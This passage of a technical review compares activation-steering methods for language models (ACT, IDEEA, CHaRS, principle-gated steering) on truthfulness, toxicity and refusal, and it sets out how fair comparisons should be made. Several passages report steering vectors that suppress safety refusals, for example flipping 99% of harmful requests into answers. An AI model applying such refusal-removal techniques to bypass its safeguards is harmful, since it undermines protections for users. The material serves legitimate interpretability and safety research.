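| Soft, σ = 2 | (0, 2.00, 0.00) | (0, 1.85, 0.15) |
| Soft, σ = 10 | (0, 1.20, 0.80) | (0, 1.05, 0.95) |

Soft routing is nearly the same as hard routing when the bandwidth is small, and it approaches steering with the pooled vector as the bandwidth grows. If the request at (1, 0, 0) is about drugs but full of technical terms, hard routing applies none of the steering it needs. A bandwidth of σ = 10 applies about half, which still isn't enough to produce a refusal at α = 1.

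### Clustering the differences between paired answers

ACT needs examples with both a good and a bad answer. TruthfulQA suits it, because each of the 817 questions comes with several true and several false answers. The method has five steps:

1. For each question, average the final-token activations over the true answers and over the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first.
2. Run k-means on these differences. Wang and colleagues used three clusters when they trained on half the questions and two when they trained on only 40.
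3. For each cluster c and each attention head, train a probe that estimates from the activation a how likely an answer is to be true: p_c(a) = sigmoid(θ_c · a). The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.
4. For each cluster, keep the 24 heads whose probes are most accurate.
5. While the model writes, replace the activation at each of those heads with

a′ = a + α Σ_c (1 − p_c(a) + β) v_c

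By default, v_c is θ_c, the weights the probe learned. With ACT's main settings (α = 12 and β = 0), probe outputs of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three clusters give multipliers of 1.2, 6 and 9.6. ACT therefore steers without determining which cluster a question belongs to. Each probe estimates truthfulness, so a false answer could score low on all three and receive all three vectors at nearly full strength.

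Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model. Their score combines the share of answers that a language model judged true with the share it judged informative, so the tested model can't do well by replying "I have no comment" to everything.

| Steering | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 23.1% |
| One vector, fixed strength | 27.6% |
| One vector, adaptive strength | 29.7% |
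| Several vectors, fixed strength | 40.4% |
| Several vectors, adaptive strength (ACT) | 42.3% |

Most of the gain came from using several vectors. Part of the reason could be that three clusters with 24 heads each can change up to 72 heads instead of 24. The full method did not shift the model's predictions more overall than the single vector did (a divergence of 0.24 against 0.27), so a larger shift does not explain the gain. But the comparison did not include randomly formed clusters, so it does not show whether the gain depends on these particular groups.

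The automated judge also overstated the improvement. It rated 24% of answers true before steering and 58% after, while human experts rated 23% and 48% true. The same vectors improved results on two other question sets by only 1.9 percentage points each. The method adds only about 2% to the running time.

### Matching clusters without pairs

Many contrastive datasets don't pair each positive example with a negative one. A researcher can still cluster the positive and negative activations separately, but must then decide which positive cluster to match with which negative one.

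*IDEEA* does this separately at each attention head, with the same number of clusters on both sides. A candidate direction runs from a negative centre to a positive one:

v = C⁺ᵢ − C⁻ⱼ

With three clusters on each side, there are 6 possible one-to-one matchings, and with six there are 720. The method tries every matching and keeps the one whose directions have the highest average cosine similarity with one another. The reasoning is that all the clusters express the same concept, so their directions should be similar.

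CHaRS uses optimal transport, a mathematical theory of how to move material from one arrangement to another at the least cost. We can picture each negative cluster as a pile of earth and each positive cluster as a hole, with sizes equal to the clusters' shares of the data. A transport plan P lists how much earth goes from each pile i to each hole j. The best plan minimises

Σ P_ij ‖b_j − a_i‖²

where a_i and b_j are the centres of the negative and positive clusters.

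Suppose the first pile holds 0.6 of the earth, the second holds 0.4, and the holes each take 0.5. The squared distance from each pile is 1 to its own hole and 9 to the other. The best plan moves 0.5 from the first pile to the first hole and 0.1 to the second hole, then moves all 0.4 from the second pile to the second hole. Multiplying each amount by its squared distance gives a total of 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.8. A plan can split a cluster, unlike a one-to-one matching, which helps when the two sets have clusters of different sizes.

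The theory behind CHaRS treats each set of activations as a Gaussian mixture, a combination of several bell-shaped clusters. The theory allows each cluster to have its own shape, but Abdullaev and colleagues find the clusters with k-means and assume that matched clusters have the same shape, so moving one onto the other requires only a shift. They also add a term to the objective that spreads the plan over more pairs of clusters. This lets them compute the plan quickly with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which rescales the rows and columns of a table in turn until both add up to the right shares.

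Both matching rules favour group vectors that resemble one another. The rule in *IDEEA* does so explicitly. Optimal transport does so when clusters of equal size match one to one, because every such matching has the same average displacement, the pooled vector. Optimal transport therefore picks the matching whose displacements vary least around that average.

This preference could hide a real conflict between groups. Suppose one group moves from (0, 0) to (2, 1) when the model refuses, and another moves from (1, 0) to (−1, 1). The true group vectors are (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and their cosine is −0.6. Swapping the endpoints changes the vectors to (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and their cosine is 0. The swap also reduces the total squared distance from 10 to 4, so both methods would produce the wrong matching and miss the conflict. This mistake happens only when refusal moves the groups past each other.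 If the distance between topics is much larger than the distance refusal moves an activation, as in the first toy model, both methods find the right pairs. Paired data, as in ACT, avoid the problem.

### Hard routing in IDEEA

Once it has matched the clusters, *IDEEA* offers two routing rules. The nearest-cluster rule finds the closest of all the positive and negative centres and uses the direction that belongs to it. The other rule, called min-perp, chooses the direction with the shortest component perpendicular to the activation:

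perpendicular component = v − [(v · a) / ‖a‖²] a

Min-perp is meant to keep as much of the activation's original meaning as possible by choosing the direction most closely aligned with the activation. But a vector that points exactly opposite to the activation also has no perpendicular component, so the rule does not guarantee alignment. It also favours short vectors unless all the vectors have the same length.

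Either way, the method scales the chosen direction and adds it at the attention heads where a probe best separates positive from negative examples. It does this at each token, so the direction can change partway through an answer.

The researchers tested the method on TruthfulQA with six models. The score is again higher for answers that are both true and informative, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Inference-time intervention (ITI) adds one difference of means at each selected attention head, which makes it the closest equivalent of the pooled vector. Spectral editing of activations (SEA) applies the same pair of projections to every input.

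| Model | No steering | ITI | SEA | *IDEEA*, min-perp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.873 | 0.785 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.835 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.271 | 0.572 |
| Average gain over no steering | | 16.2% | 17.4% | 34.2% |

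The nearest-cluster rule gained 28.5% on average, and one of the two rules scored best on four of the six models.

Min-perp's lead over SEA depends on one model, Gemma 2 2B, which started from such a low score that doubling it greatly raises the average percentage gain. Without that model, the average gain is 19.9% for min-perp and 21.4% for SEA. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 9.9% over the best method that treats every input alike, but that figure appears to exclude SEA.

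ITI is the more useful comparison for the question of hidden groups because it also adds vectors at selected heads and differs mainly in using only one per head. Min-perp beat ITI on four models and lost narrowly on Mistral and Gemma 2 9B. On Llama 2 7B, where the gap was largest, min-perp's gain over no steering came entirely from more informative answers. The share of informative answers rose from 63.0% to 84.8%, while the share of true ones fell from 93.7% to 92.9%. The model declined to answer 8% of the questions, down from 37% without steering.

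The researchers suggest that truthful answers come in several kinds, including confident statements, careful hedges and refusals to comment, and that a single vector pushes the model towards the kind it produces most easily. This explanation fits the lower refusal rate, but SEA, which doesn't use groups, also brought refusals down, to 7.6%.

Two other tests used Llama 3 8B. One measured how often steering turned a left-leaning opinion into a right-leaning one. The other, which used vectors from a separate safety dataset, measured how often the model responded safely to prompts written to provoke toxic answers. The single-vector methods in the table include contrastive activation addition (CAA) and one feature direction from a sparse autoencoder.

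| Steering | Opinions changed | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 74.0% |
| ITI | 36.6% | 79.1% |
| CAA | 45.6% | 77.3% |
| SEA | 12.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.2% | 91.7% |
| *IDEEA*, min-perp | 50.6% | 78.9% |
| *IDEEA*, nearest cluster | 46.2% | 84.7% |

On toxicity, the nearest-cluster rule improved on ITI by 5.6 percentage points, while min-perp did no better than ITI. The autoencoder feature did better than all of them with just one direction. A weak result from a pooled vector therefore doesn't prove that one direction is too few, because averaging may miss a better one. But the feature method was unreliable. It failed completely on political opinions and worsened TruthfulQA scores on all three models that had a suitable autoencoder.

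### How many clusters?

The number of clusters is *IDEEA*'s most direct evidence about whether its groups are natural. For the main results, the researchers tried every number from two to six and kept the one that scored best on part of the evaluation questions. They also tested two looser versions of the method.

The first version drops the fixed matching. For each input, it finds the nearest positive centre and the nearest negative centre and subtracts one from the other. It scored lower than the nearest-cluster rule on all six models, by 0.033 on average.

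The second version also chooses how many positive and negative clusters to use at each head. It picks the numbers with the highest silhouette scores, which measure how tight and well separated the clusters are. This lowered the score on every model, by another 0.041 on average. The resulting score was worse than ITI's on four of the six models, equal on one, and better only on Llama 2 7B.

If each head's activations formed distinct groups that needed different directions, we would expect the best-separated clusters to help. The researchers attribute the drop in performance to noise in the clustering, which a fixed and equal number of clusters limits. That could be right, but the silhouette score might also favour clusters that reflect topic rather than truthfulness. This version also can't return a single cluster, so it has to split a head's activations even when they form one group.

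The best fixed number of clusters does not seem to be a property of the model, since it can change with the routing rule. When the researchers tuned on all the evaluation questions, Gemma 2 9B did best with six clusters under min-perp but two under the nearest-cluster rule. However, the scores for neighbouring numbers may have been close.

Steering at many heads raises another problem, because changing an early layer alters the activations in later layers, and clusters computed from the original activations may no longer fit. The researchers acknowledge this but have not measured it. CHaRS has a sequential version that avoids the problem by computing each layer's clusters only after steering all the earlier layers.

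### Soft routing in CHaRS

CHaRS computes a displacement v_ij = b_j − a_i for every pair of negative and positive clusters. For an activation x, it then adds α times the mixture

v̂(x) = Σ P_ij k(x, a_i) v_ij / Σ P_ij k(x, a_i)

where k(x, a_i) = exp(−‖x − a_i‖² / 2σ²) is the kernel from the worked example. A displacement gets more weight if the transport plan moves more material along it and if it starts near x.

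With one cluster on each side, this formula gives the pooled vector. The centres are then the averages of the two sets, a and b, the plan has a single entry equal to 1, and the kernel cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The result is b − a, the difference of means, for every x.

CHaRS also reduces to the pooled vector with any number of clusters if the kernel gives them all the same value. The mixture is then Σ P_ij (b_j − a_i). Because the rows and columns of the plan add up to the clusters' shares, this equals the average positive activation minus the average negative one. We can therefore think of CHaRS as the pooled vector plus a correction that depends on the input and whose size is controlled by the bandwidth.

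Abdullaev and colleagues base the bandwidth on the median squared distance from the input to the cluster centres. If σ² equals that median, the correction is modest. With two clusters of equal size, the nearer one gets a weight of at most 0.73, even if the activation lies at its centre. With 15 equal clusters, the limit is 0.19. If the two groups' vectors are perpendicular, the two-cluster correction raises the push on an input from half the required strength to at most 73% of it. An activation far from all the centres is about equally far from each, so it receives nearly the pooled vector. This makes CHaRS safer than hard routing on unfamiliar inputs but limits how well it could correct a true reversal.

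A variant of CHaRS keeps the pooled vector and only the main directions of the correction. With K clusters on each side, the correction has at most 2K − 2 independent directions, or 18 with ten clusters on each side. The variant performed about as well as the full method.

The clusters partly reflect how people phrase requests. Abdullaev and colleagues divided harmful instructions into ten clusters using activations from Gemma 2 9B and labelled them by reading examples. All four examples listed for the "theft and fraud planning" cluster begin with "Outline", while an instruction about stealing credit card details through a fake shop falls in another cluster. Most examples in a cluster about harmful software tools begin with "Develop". The clusters may still be useful for steering, but they don't clearly correspond to different reasons for refusing.

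The toxicity experiment steered three models from toxic towards neutral text on 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. The baseline, Linear-AcT, also steers layer by layer but learns one affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift) for all inputs. A trained classifier and a language model rated the results.

| Model | Steering | Toxic (classifier) | Toxic (language model) | MMLU score |
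|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 2.9% | 10.8% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Linear-AcT | 0.7% | 4.6% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | CHaRS | 0.5% | 3.6% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 4.8% | 14.6% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Linear-AcT | 1.9% | 7.7% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | CHaRS | 1.2% | 4.8% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 3.4% | 10.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Linear-AcT | 1.8% | 6.1% | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CHaRS | 1.0% | 5.0% | 73.4% |

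CHaRS reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT on all three models, though on Gemma the gap is within the reported variation between runs. Gemma also lost 2.3 points on MMLU with CHaRS, about twice as much as with Linear-AcT. Abdullaev and colleagues conclude that general ability did not suffer, although all three models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text.

This experiment leaves out the pooled vector, so it can't show whether several displacements work better than their average. The same is true of a test on an image generator, where 44 people compared pictures steered by the two methods. They preferred CHaRS 79% of the time for matching a sketch style, but only 54% for a cyberpunk style. In a separate comparison with pooled vectors, CHaRS suppressed refusal somewhat more effectively across seven models.

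### Labelled principles instead of clusters

Adaptive multi-principle steering defines its groups in advance, so it doesn't have to find them. Li and colleagues wrote 20 safety principles, covering areas such as physical harm, privacy, child safety and medical misinformation. They work with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and want both the steps and the answer to be safe. Two language models score each output on every principle from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe violation).

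For each principle k, the method takes outputs with a score of at least 4 and asks the same model for a safer version, showing it the judges' explanation of what was wrong. It keeps the new version only if the score drops to 1. The direction for the principle runs from the average "unsafe" activation to the average "safe" one:

v_k = (μ_k,safe − μ_k,unsafe) / ‖μ_k,safe − μ_k,unsafe‖

A gate then compares the new prompt's activation h with both averages:

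g_k(h) = ‖h − μ_k,safe‖ − ‖h − μ_k,unsafe‖

If g_k(h) is above zero, the activation h is closer to the unsafe average than to the safe one, and the method adds α v_k. For example, if h is at distance 5 from the safe average and 4 from the unsafe average for privacy, but 3 and 6 for child safety, the method adds only the privacy vector. A request can violate several principles at once, and hard routing could not account for this.

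The directions may not encode the principles they are labeled with. Li and colleagues record activations on the prompt, before the model writes anything, so the answer cannot affect them. The two averages can therefore differ only because the safer versions came from longer prompts that contained the judges' criticism, or because some prompts never produced a safe version. All 20 directions may partly encode the presence of a correction.

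The table shows how many of the about 2,000 prompts in each set had an unsafe result before and after steering. The second set came from benchmarks not used to build the vectors.

| Model | Test set | Unsafe reasoning | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Held-out | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | New sources | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Held-out | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 |
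| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | New sources | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Held-out | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | New sources | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 |

Unsafe results fell in every row. The 7B DeepSeek model kept 97.7% of its average score on three tests of general ability, while MiMo lost more. The steered models may also have refused harmless requests more often, which these tests do not measure.

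This improvement probably did not come from 20 separate corrections. Li and colleagues steer only once, at the end of the prompt, by changing the output of the model's last layer. No later layer processes that output, so the change can directly affect only the first token the model generates, and it affects the rest of the response only through that token. The steering is also very strong, because each open gate adds a vector twice as long as the activation itself.

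They tested the gates against a version that always adds all 20 vectors. Of 20 prompts, the 1.5B model gave unsafe results on 12 without steering, 3 with gates and 11 with every vector. For the 7B model, the counts were 16, 8 and 11. They conclude that irrelevant directions interfere with relevant ones. But the version without gates also steers much harder. If the directions have an average cosine of 0.5, the sum of all 20 is about six times as long as the sum of three. Li and colleagues found that raising α a quarter above its best value made steering less effective. A fairer test would scale the summed vectors to the same length in both versions and include a third version with one pooled safety vector.

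## Do several directions work better than one, and is it because of the groups?

Several directions sometimes work better than the pooled vector, but the most careful test so far does not show that the groups are the reason. Makarov re-tested CHaRS, the soft-routing method that matches clusters by optimal transport, and found that with its default toxicity settings it steers almost exactly like the pooled vector. A modified version did better, but so did a nearly constant vector built from the same clusters. Changing the training examples can also make a single vector much stronger or weaker without any routing.

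### Why the cluster displacements average to the pooled vector

Suppose we want to steer from toxic text to clean text. Let aᵢ be the centre of toxic cluster i and pᵢ its share of the toxic activations, with bⱼ and qⱼ the same for clean cluster j. The transport plan P lists how much of each toxic cluster goes to each clean one. The displacement of cluster i runs from its centre to the average of the clean centres that the plan sends it to:

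Dᵢ = (1/pᵢ) Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ bⱼ − aᵢ

Makarov proves that the displacements, weighted by cluster size, always add up to the pooled vector v, as the group vectors do in paired data:

p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + … + p_K D_K = v

1. Multiplying Dᵢ by pᵢ gives Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ bⱼ − pᵢaᵢ.
2. Add these up over all toxic clusters. The subtracted terms come to Σ pᵢaᵢ, which is the average of all toxic activations, because each cluster's average counts in proportion to its size.
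3. In the remaining terms, each clean centre bⱼ has a weight equal to everything the plan sends to it. A plan must fill each clean cluster exactly, so this weight is qⱼ, and the terms add up to the average of all clean activations.
4. The clean average minus the toxic average is the pooled vector.

The proof uses only the totals that leave and reach each cluster, so the matching doesn't matter. For example, suppose toxic cluster A has 75% of the toxic activations and its centre at (0, 0), while B has the other 25% and its centre at (4, 0). Clean clusters C and D have 75% and 25% of the clean activations, with centres at (0, 2) and (4, 6). The toxic average is (1, 0) and the clean average is (1, 3), so the pooled vector is (0, 3). The last column shows the push on a token near B, which gets weights of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B.

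| Matching | A's displacement | B's displacement | Average weighted by size | Push near B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C, B to D | (0, 2) | (0, 6) | (0, 3) | (0, 5.6) |
| Both spread over C and D by size | (1, 3) | (−3, 3) | (0, 3) | (−2.6, 3) |
| B to C, A to what remains | (1.33, 3.33) | (−4, 2) | (0, 3) | (−3.47, 2.13) |

With routing weights wᵢ(x), the push on an activation x differs from the pooled vector by

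Σ (wᵢ(x) − pᵢ) Dᵢ

This kind of clustered method can therefore differ from the pooled vector only where its routing weights differ from the cluster sizes. If the weights stay close to those sizes, adding clusters or improving the matching changes almost nothing.

The identity requires a plan that accounts for cluster sizes. The one-to-one matching in *IDEEA* ignores cluster sizes, so its average push may not equal the pooled vector.

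### CHaRS at its default settings

Makarov steered two small base models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and IBM's Granite 3.1 2B. He built every vector from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean online comments. The models continued 3,000 toxic prompts for up to 50 tokens each, and a classifier called toxic-bert estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic. Makarov measured fluency with perplexity, which is lower when a separate language model predicts the text better.

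Without steering, average toxicity was 0.167 for Gemma and 0.213 for Granite. The pooled vector at a multiplier of 3 reduced it to 0.025 and 0.050, so several directions had little left to reduce.

The released CHaRS code averages each comment's activations into one point and sorts these points into four clusters, but then steers individual tokens. The four centres lie close together and far from any single token, so each token is about equally far from all of them. For the median token, the largest kernel value was only 1.11 to 1.29 times the smallest, and the routing weights differed from the cluster sizes by 1.6% to 2.6%. The average push was within 3% of the pooled vector.

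When Makarov steered at one layer, toxicity did not differ significantly between the two methods. At a multiplier of 2, the methods produced identical text for about half of the prompts.

CHaRS's developers apply it at every layer, so Makarov also used their code to compare CHaRS with adding the pooled vector at every layer. Two models, two strengths and two measures gave eight tests. Makarov decided beforehand to call the methods equivalent if the 90% interval for their relative difference lay within ±10% for toxicity and ±2% for perplexity. All eight tests met this standard. Toxicity with CHaRS was between 1.6% lower and 3.1% higher than with the pooled vector.

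These tests make the comparison that was missing from the original toxicity experiment. But Makarov did not test the larger models on which CHaRS had shown its clearest lead. The result also depends on averaging over each comment's tokens. When the clusters were built from each comment's last token instead, the default settings left 34% less toxicity than the corresponding pooled vector on Granite at a multiplier of 3, but the difference on Gemma was not significant.

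### Narrower routing

The identity suggests that a clustered method needs sharper routing to differ from the pooled vector. Makarov therefore clustered individual tokens, used 32 clusters and cut the bandwidth to a tenth of the default. With the default bandwidth, one cluster in the nearer half can get at most 2.7 times the weight of another in that half. The narrower bandwidth raises this limit to about 22,000 times. In practice, the routing was still fairly soft, with a token's largest weight averaging about a third.

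Stronger steering lowers toxicity but also damages the text, so comparing methods at the same multiplier may only show that one steers more strongly. Makarov therefore ran the pooled vector at multipliers of up to 6 and compared perplexity at equal toxicity. The table shows how each clustered method, at a multiplier of 3, differs from the pooled vector.

| Method | Gemma: toxicity | Gemma: perplexity at matched toxicity | Granite: toxicity | Granite: perplexity at matched toxicity |
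|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS defaults, one layer | +2% | −1.4% | +1% | −0.3% |
| 32 clusters, narrow routing | −39% | −7.2% | −61% | −12.5% |
| 4 clusters, narrow routing | −31% | −2.9% | −18% | +1.9% |
| Nearly constant vector | −30% | −2.0% | −29% | −7.5% |

Across three random starts of the clustering, the 32-cluster version left 37% to 39% less toxicity than the pooled vector on Gemma and 51% to 61% less on Granite. At equal strength, its text was somewhat less fluent, with a median perplexity 17% higher on Granite. But the pooled vector needed multipliers of about 3.7 and 4.4 to reach the same toxicity, and at those strengths its text was less fluent than the 32-cluster version's. The 32-cluster version also kept its toxicity advantage when the models' weights were compressed to eight or four bits.

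The gain on Gemma is less certain because it depends on the classifier. Toxic-bert was trained on comments from the same collection that Makarov used for steering, so the method may have learned to remove exactly what toxic-bert detects. A classifier for offensive language found only 9% less toxicity on Gemma, while one for implicit hate found 21% less, which was not significant. On Granite, the same classifiers found 18% and 56% less.

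The clusters also separate kinds of words rather than kinds of toxicity such as insults and threats. Most of the largest clusters contain function words and other frequent words, and the clusters with the longest displacements contain profanity, slurs and garbled strings. The 32-cluster version pushed function words and punctuation 11% to 17% less along the pooled direction than the pooled vector did, and pushed words typical of toxic comments slightly more. So even if the clusters caused the gain, they distinguish words within a comment rather than hidden groups of examples.

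### A constant vector from the same clusters

The nearly constant vector in the table comes from the same 32 clusters and the same transport plan. Makarov made the routing so wide that every token gets almost the same weights, and ignored cluster size, so each cluster gets a weight of about 1/32. In the two-cluster example, with A matched to C and B to D, equal weights give every token (0, 4) instead of (0, 3).

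Steering with this vector treats inputs almost identically, yet it left about 30% less toxicity than steering with the pooled vector on both models. A sizeable gain therefore does not require treating different tokens differently.

Part of this gain comes from stronger steering. Along the pooled direction, the nearly constant vector is 10% longer than the pooled vector on Gemma and 4% longer on Granite, so a multiplier of 3 acts like 3.3 on Gemma and 3.1 on Granite. Judging by how fast toxicity falls as the pooled vector gets stronger, the extra length alone would reduce toxicity by about 19% on Gemma and 8% on Granite. The rest presumably comes from the vector's slightly different direction. The fluency results fit this explanation, because the improvement at matched toxicity was significant only on Granite.

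Equal weights may improve the direction because they let small clusters count as much as large ones. If the profanity clusters are small, the pooled vector dilutes them, as it dilutes a rare group. A single reweighted vector could correct some of this dilution without routing.

Routing may still help. On Granite, the 32-cluster version reduced toxicity further than the nearly constant vector did, by an amount equal to 32% of the toxicity left by the pooled vector. On Gemma, the difference in toxicity was not significant, but the 32-cluster version produced more fluent text at matched toxicity. However, the two versions differ both in bandwidth and in whether cluster size counts, so Makarov concludes that the role of treating tokens differently remains open.

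Makarov also lists several alternatives that the study did not test: a single vector equal to the 32-cluster version's average push, a random matching of the same clusters, and a separate difference of means inside each token cluster. The study is also limited to one behaviour in two models of about two billion parameters, and it has no human ratings. Makarov chose the settings partly from pilot runs on the prompts later used for testing.

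### Input-dependent steering without clusters

In *Kernelized Activation Steering*, Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared CHaRS with the pooled vector on safety-related behaviours. Two of these researchers also worked on CHaRS. The team tuned each method on 50 multiple-choice questions per behaviour and tested it on 50 others. A system prompt discouraged the behaviour, and the score is the average probability the steered model gave to the answer that showed it.

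Their own method computes a direction for each activation from the individual training examples, without clustering them. It moves the activation toward nearby examples of the desired behaviour and away from nearby examples of the opposite behaviour. With the simplest similarity measure, the method reduces to the pooled vector.

| Model | Steering | All six behaviours | Corrigibility | Other five |
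|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Pooled vector | 80.5% | 71.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | CHaRS | 84.4% | 96.0% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Kernel method | 83.9% | 84.9% | 83.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Pooled vector | 66.3% | 80.1% | 63.6% |
| Mistral 7B | CHaRS | 65.8% | 80.2% | 63.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Kernel method | 81.3% | 92.9% | 78.9% |

CHaRS's lead on Gemma comes entirely from corrigibility, and it had no lead on Mistral. Clusters could help with corrigibility in Gemma, but this experiment didn't compare them with random clusters or a constant vector.

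The kernel method's 15-point lead on Mistral suggests that adapting steering to the input can help even when nobody divides the examples into groups. The method might still use the groups implicitly, or the answer letters, since all the examples were multiple-choice. It also had more settings to tune, because the researchers chose among five similarity measures, each with its own parameters, in addition to the layer and strength.

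On harmful requests, CHaRS suppressed refusal only about one percentage point more than the pooled vector in each of three models. With 100 test prompts, this difference could easily be chance. CHaRS also made the text less fluent in two of the models. On the test text, its perplexity was 18% higher than the pooled vector's on Qwen2.5 7B and 27% higher on Llama 3.1 8B, although the researchers had limited perplexity to 5% above the unsteered level when choosing settings.

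### How much the training examples matter

A pooled vector may perform badly because of the examples used to build it, rather than because one direction is too few. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) measured how much the examples matter for refusal. They built one vector from each of seven safety datasets, using 128 refused and 128 answered requests from each, and scaled the vectors to the same length.

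The vectors were tested at many strengths on Tülu 3 8B, an open model with public fine-tuning data. A prompt counted as flipped if at least one strength made the model answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one without producing garbled text. The overall score is the average of the flip rates for harmful and harmless requests.

| Source of the vector | Harmful requests flipped to answers | Harmless requests flipped to refusals | Overall |
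|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 95.4% | 100% | 97.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.8% | 100% | 92.9% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 46.0% | 100% | 73.0% |
| All seven datasets pooled | 94.9% | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| Random direction | 11.7% | 24.7% | 18.2% |

Every dataset gave a vector that could make the model refuse, but the vectors differed greatly in how well they removed refusal. A developer who tested only one of these uses would misjudge how much the examples matter.

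Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between vectors from different datasets. Their average cosine was about 0.76, while a vector from a random third of one dataset typically had a cosine of about 0.99 with the vector from the full dataset. Still, 128 examples of each kind may be enough for some datasets and too few for others, since Braun found that vectors from different behaviour datasets converge at different rates.

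Mixing the sources did no visible harm. The vector from all seven datasets scored 97.3%, while the separate vectors averaged 91.9%. Vectors from ten random samples of the pool, each with 128 refused and 128 answered requests, scored between 94.9% and 98.1%. Combining datasets that produce different vectors therefore doesn't necessarily produce a bad vector.

The answered examples matter too. The vector from another dataset, CoCoNot, scored 92.4%, while a version whose refused and answered requests both came from Tülu's own training data scored 65.8%. A vector from Panickssery and colleagues' refusal pairs, recorded at the answer letter, scored 16.8%, no better than a random direction. Recording over the whole answer raised this to 45.9%, so the poor result was partly due to where the activations were recorded.

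Bodin and colleagues expected that examples from a model's own fine-tuning would give the best vectors. On Tülu, the three datasets from its fine-tuning data scored 6.6 points higher on average than the other four. But the gap was larger, at 9.0 points, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which as far as anyone knows was not trained on any of them. Leaving out the Do-Not-Answer dataset shrinks the gap to 1.2 points on Tülu and 3.9 on Llama. The three datasets' advantage therefore probably doesn't come from the model having trained on them.

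These scores use the best strength for each prompt, so they show what a vector can do, not how well any single setting works. The experiments also covered only one layer in two related models. Even so, a study comparing one vector with several should build them all from the same examples and check that the single vector is a good one. Selecting consistent instruction pairs, as Robertson and colleagues did, can also improve a single vector for some concepts.

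### What a fair comparison needs

A search over settings can make even a random vector look useful, so each method should get the same number of trials, and the final test should use new prompts. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), random vectors came within 0.19 to 1.29 points of the real ones on a test of sentence relations, partly because the search picked layers, strengths and positions that suited them. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tuning the CCS method separately for each concept raised its scores by 0.14 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 2.

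The same multiplier can steer by different amounts in different methods. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses the angle of rotation as a common scale for several methods, but two methods can rotate activations by the same angle and still damage the text differently. A better comparison adjusts the strengths until the methods have the same side effects and then compares the intended effect, or matches the intended effect and compares the side effects, as Makarov did. For refusal, the side effects should include over-refusal and safety under attack.

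A single measure can miss damage to the text. When Makarov used a plan that spread each toxic cluster over nearly all the clean ones, the narrow-routing version began to write repeated fragments. On Granite, this broken text scored 36% less toxic than the normal version's text at a multiplier of 2. On Gemma, perplexity fell as the text got worse, because repeated text is easy to predict. Counting distinct four-word sequences revealed the repetition.

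To test whether the groups matter, a researcher can divide the examples at random into groups the same sizes as the real clusters, then apply the same routing and tuning. If the real clusters do no better than the random groups, the gain comes from the added directions, routing and tuning. The test needs several random partitions and clustering seeds because results can depend on the seed, as they did for Hiramatsu and colleagues.

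Random vectors of the same length provide a further check. In several conditions of *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026), the chosen steering vector did not clearly outperform 20 random ones at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors of matched length and subtracts their effects from the steering vector's.

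**A constant vector from the same clusters.** Random partitions can't show whether routing matters, because their group vectors will all be close to the pooled vector. The researcher should also average the pushes that the clustered method gives on validation inputs and add that one vector to every test input. The researcher could also shuffle the routing, so that each input receives the weights computed for a different one. This keeps the same pushes but breaks their connection to the inputs. If either control works as well as the full method, the gain does not come from matching directions to inputs.

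**Scores for the worst group.** In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. A multiplier of 8 moved nearly all of them but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant. Using several directions would be most valuable on such prompts, but the average score can improve even if steering works no better on them.

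Makarov's results also varied between prompts. At a multiplier of 2, the 32-cluster version lowered toxicity by more than 0.05 compared with the pooled vector on 5.9% of Gemma's prompts and 10.2% of Granite's, but raised it by more than 0.05 on 4.5% and 7.0%. It is unknown whether the prompts where toxicity rose have anything in common.

Researchers should choose the groups before looking at the results. If 3,000 prompts are split into 20 equal groups that all have a true success rate of 50%, the worst group will typically score about 7.6 percentage points below 50% by chance. A group that looks bad only after a search through many possible groups needs a second test on new prompts.
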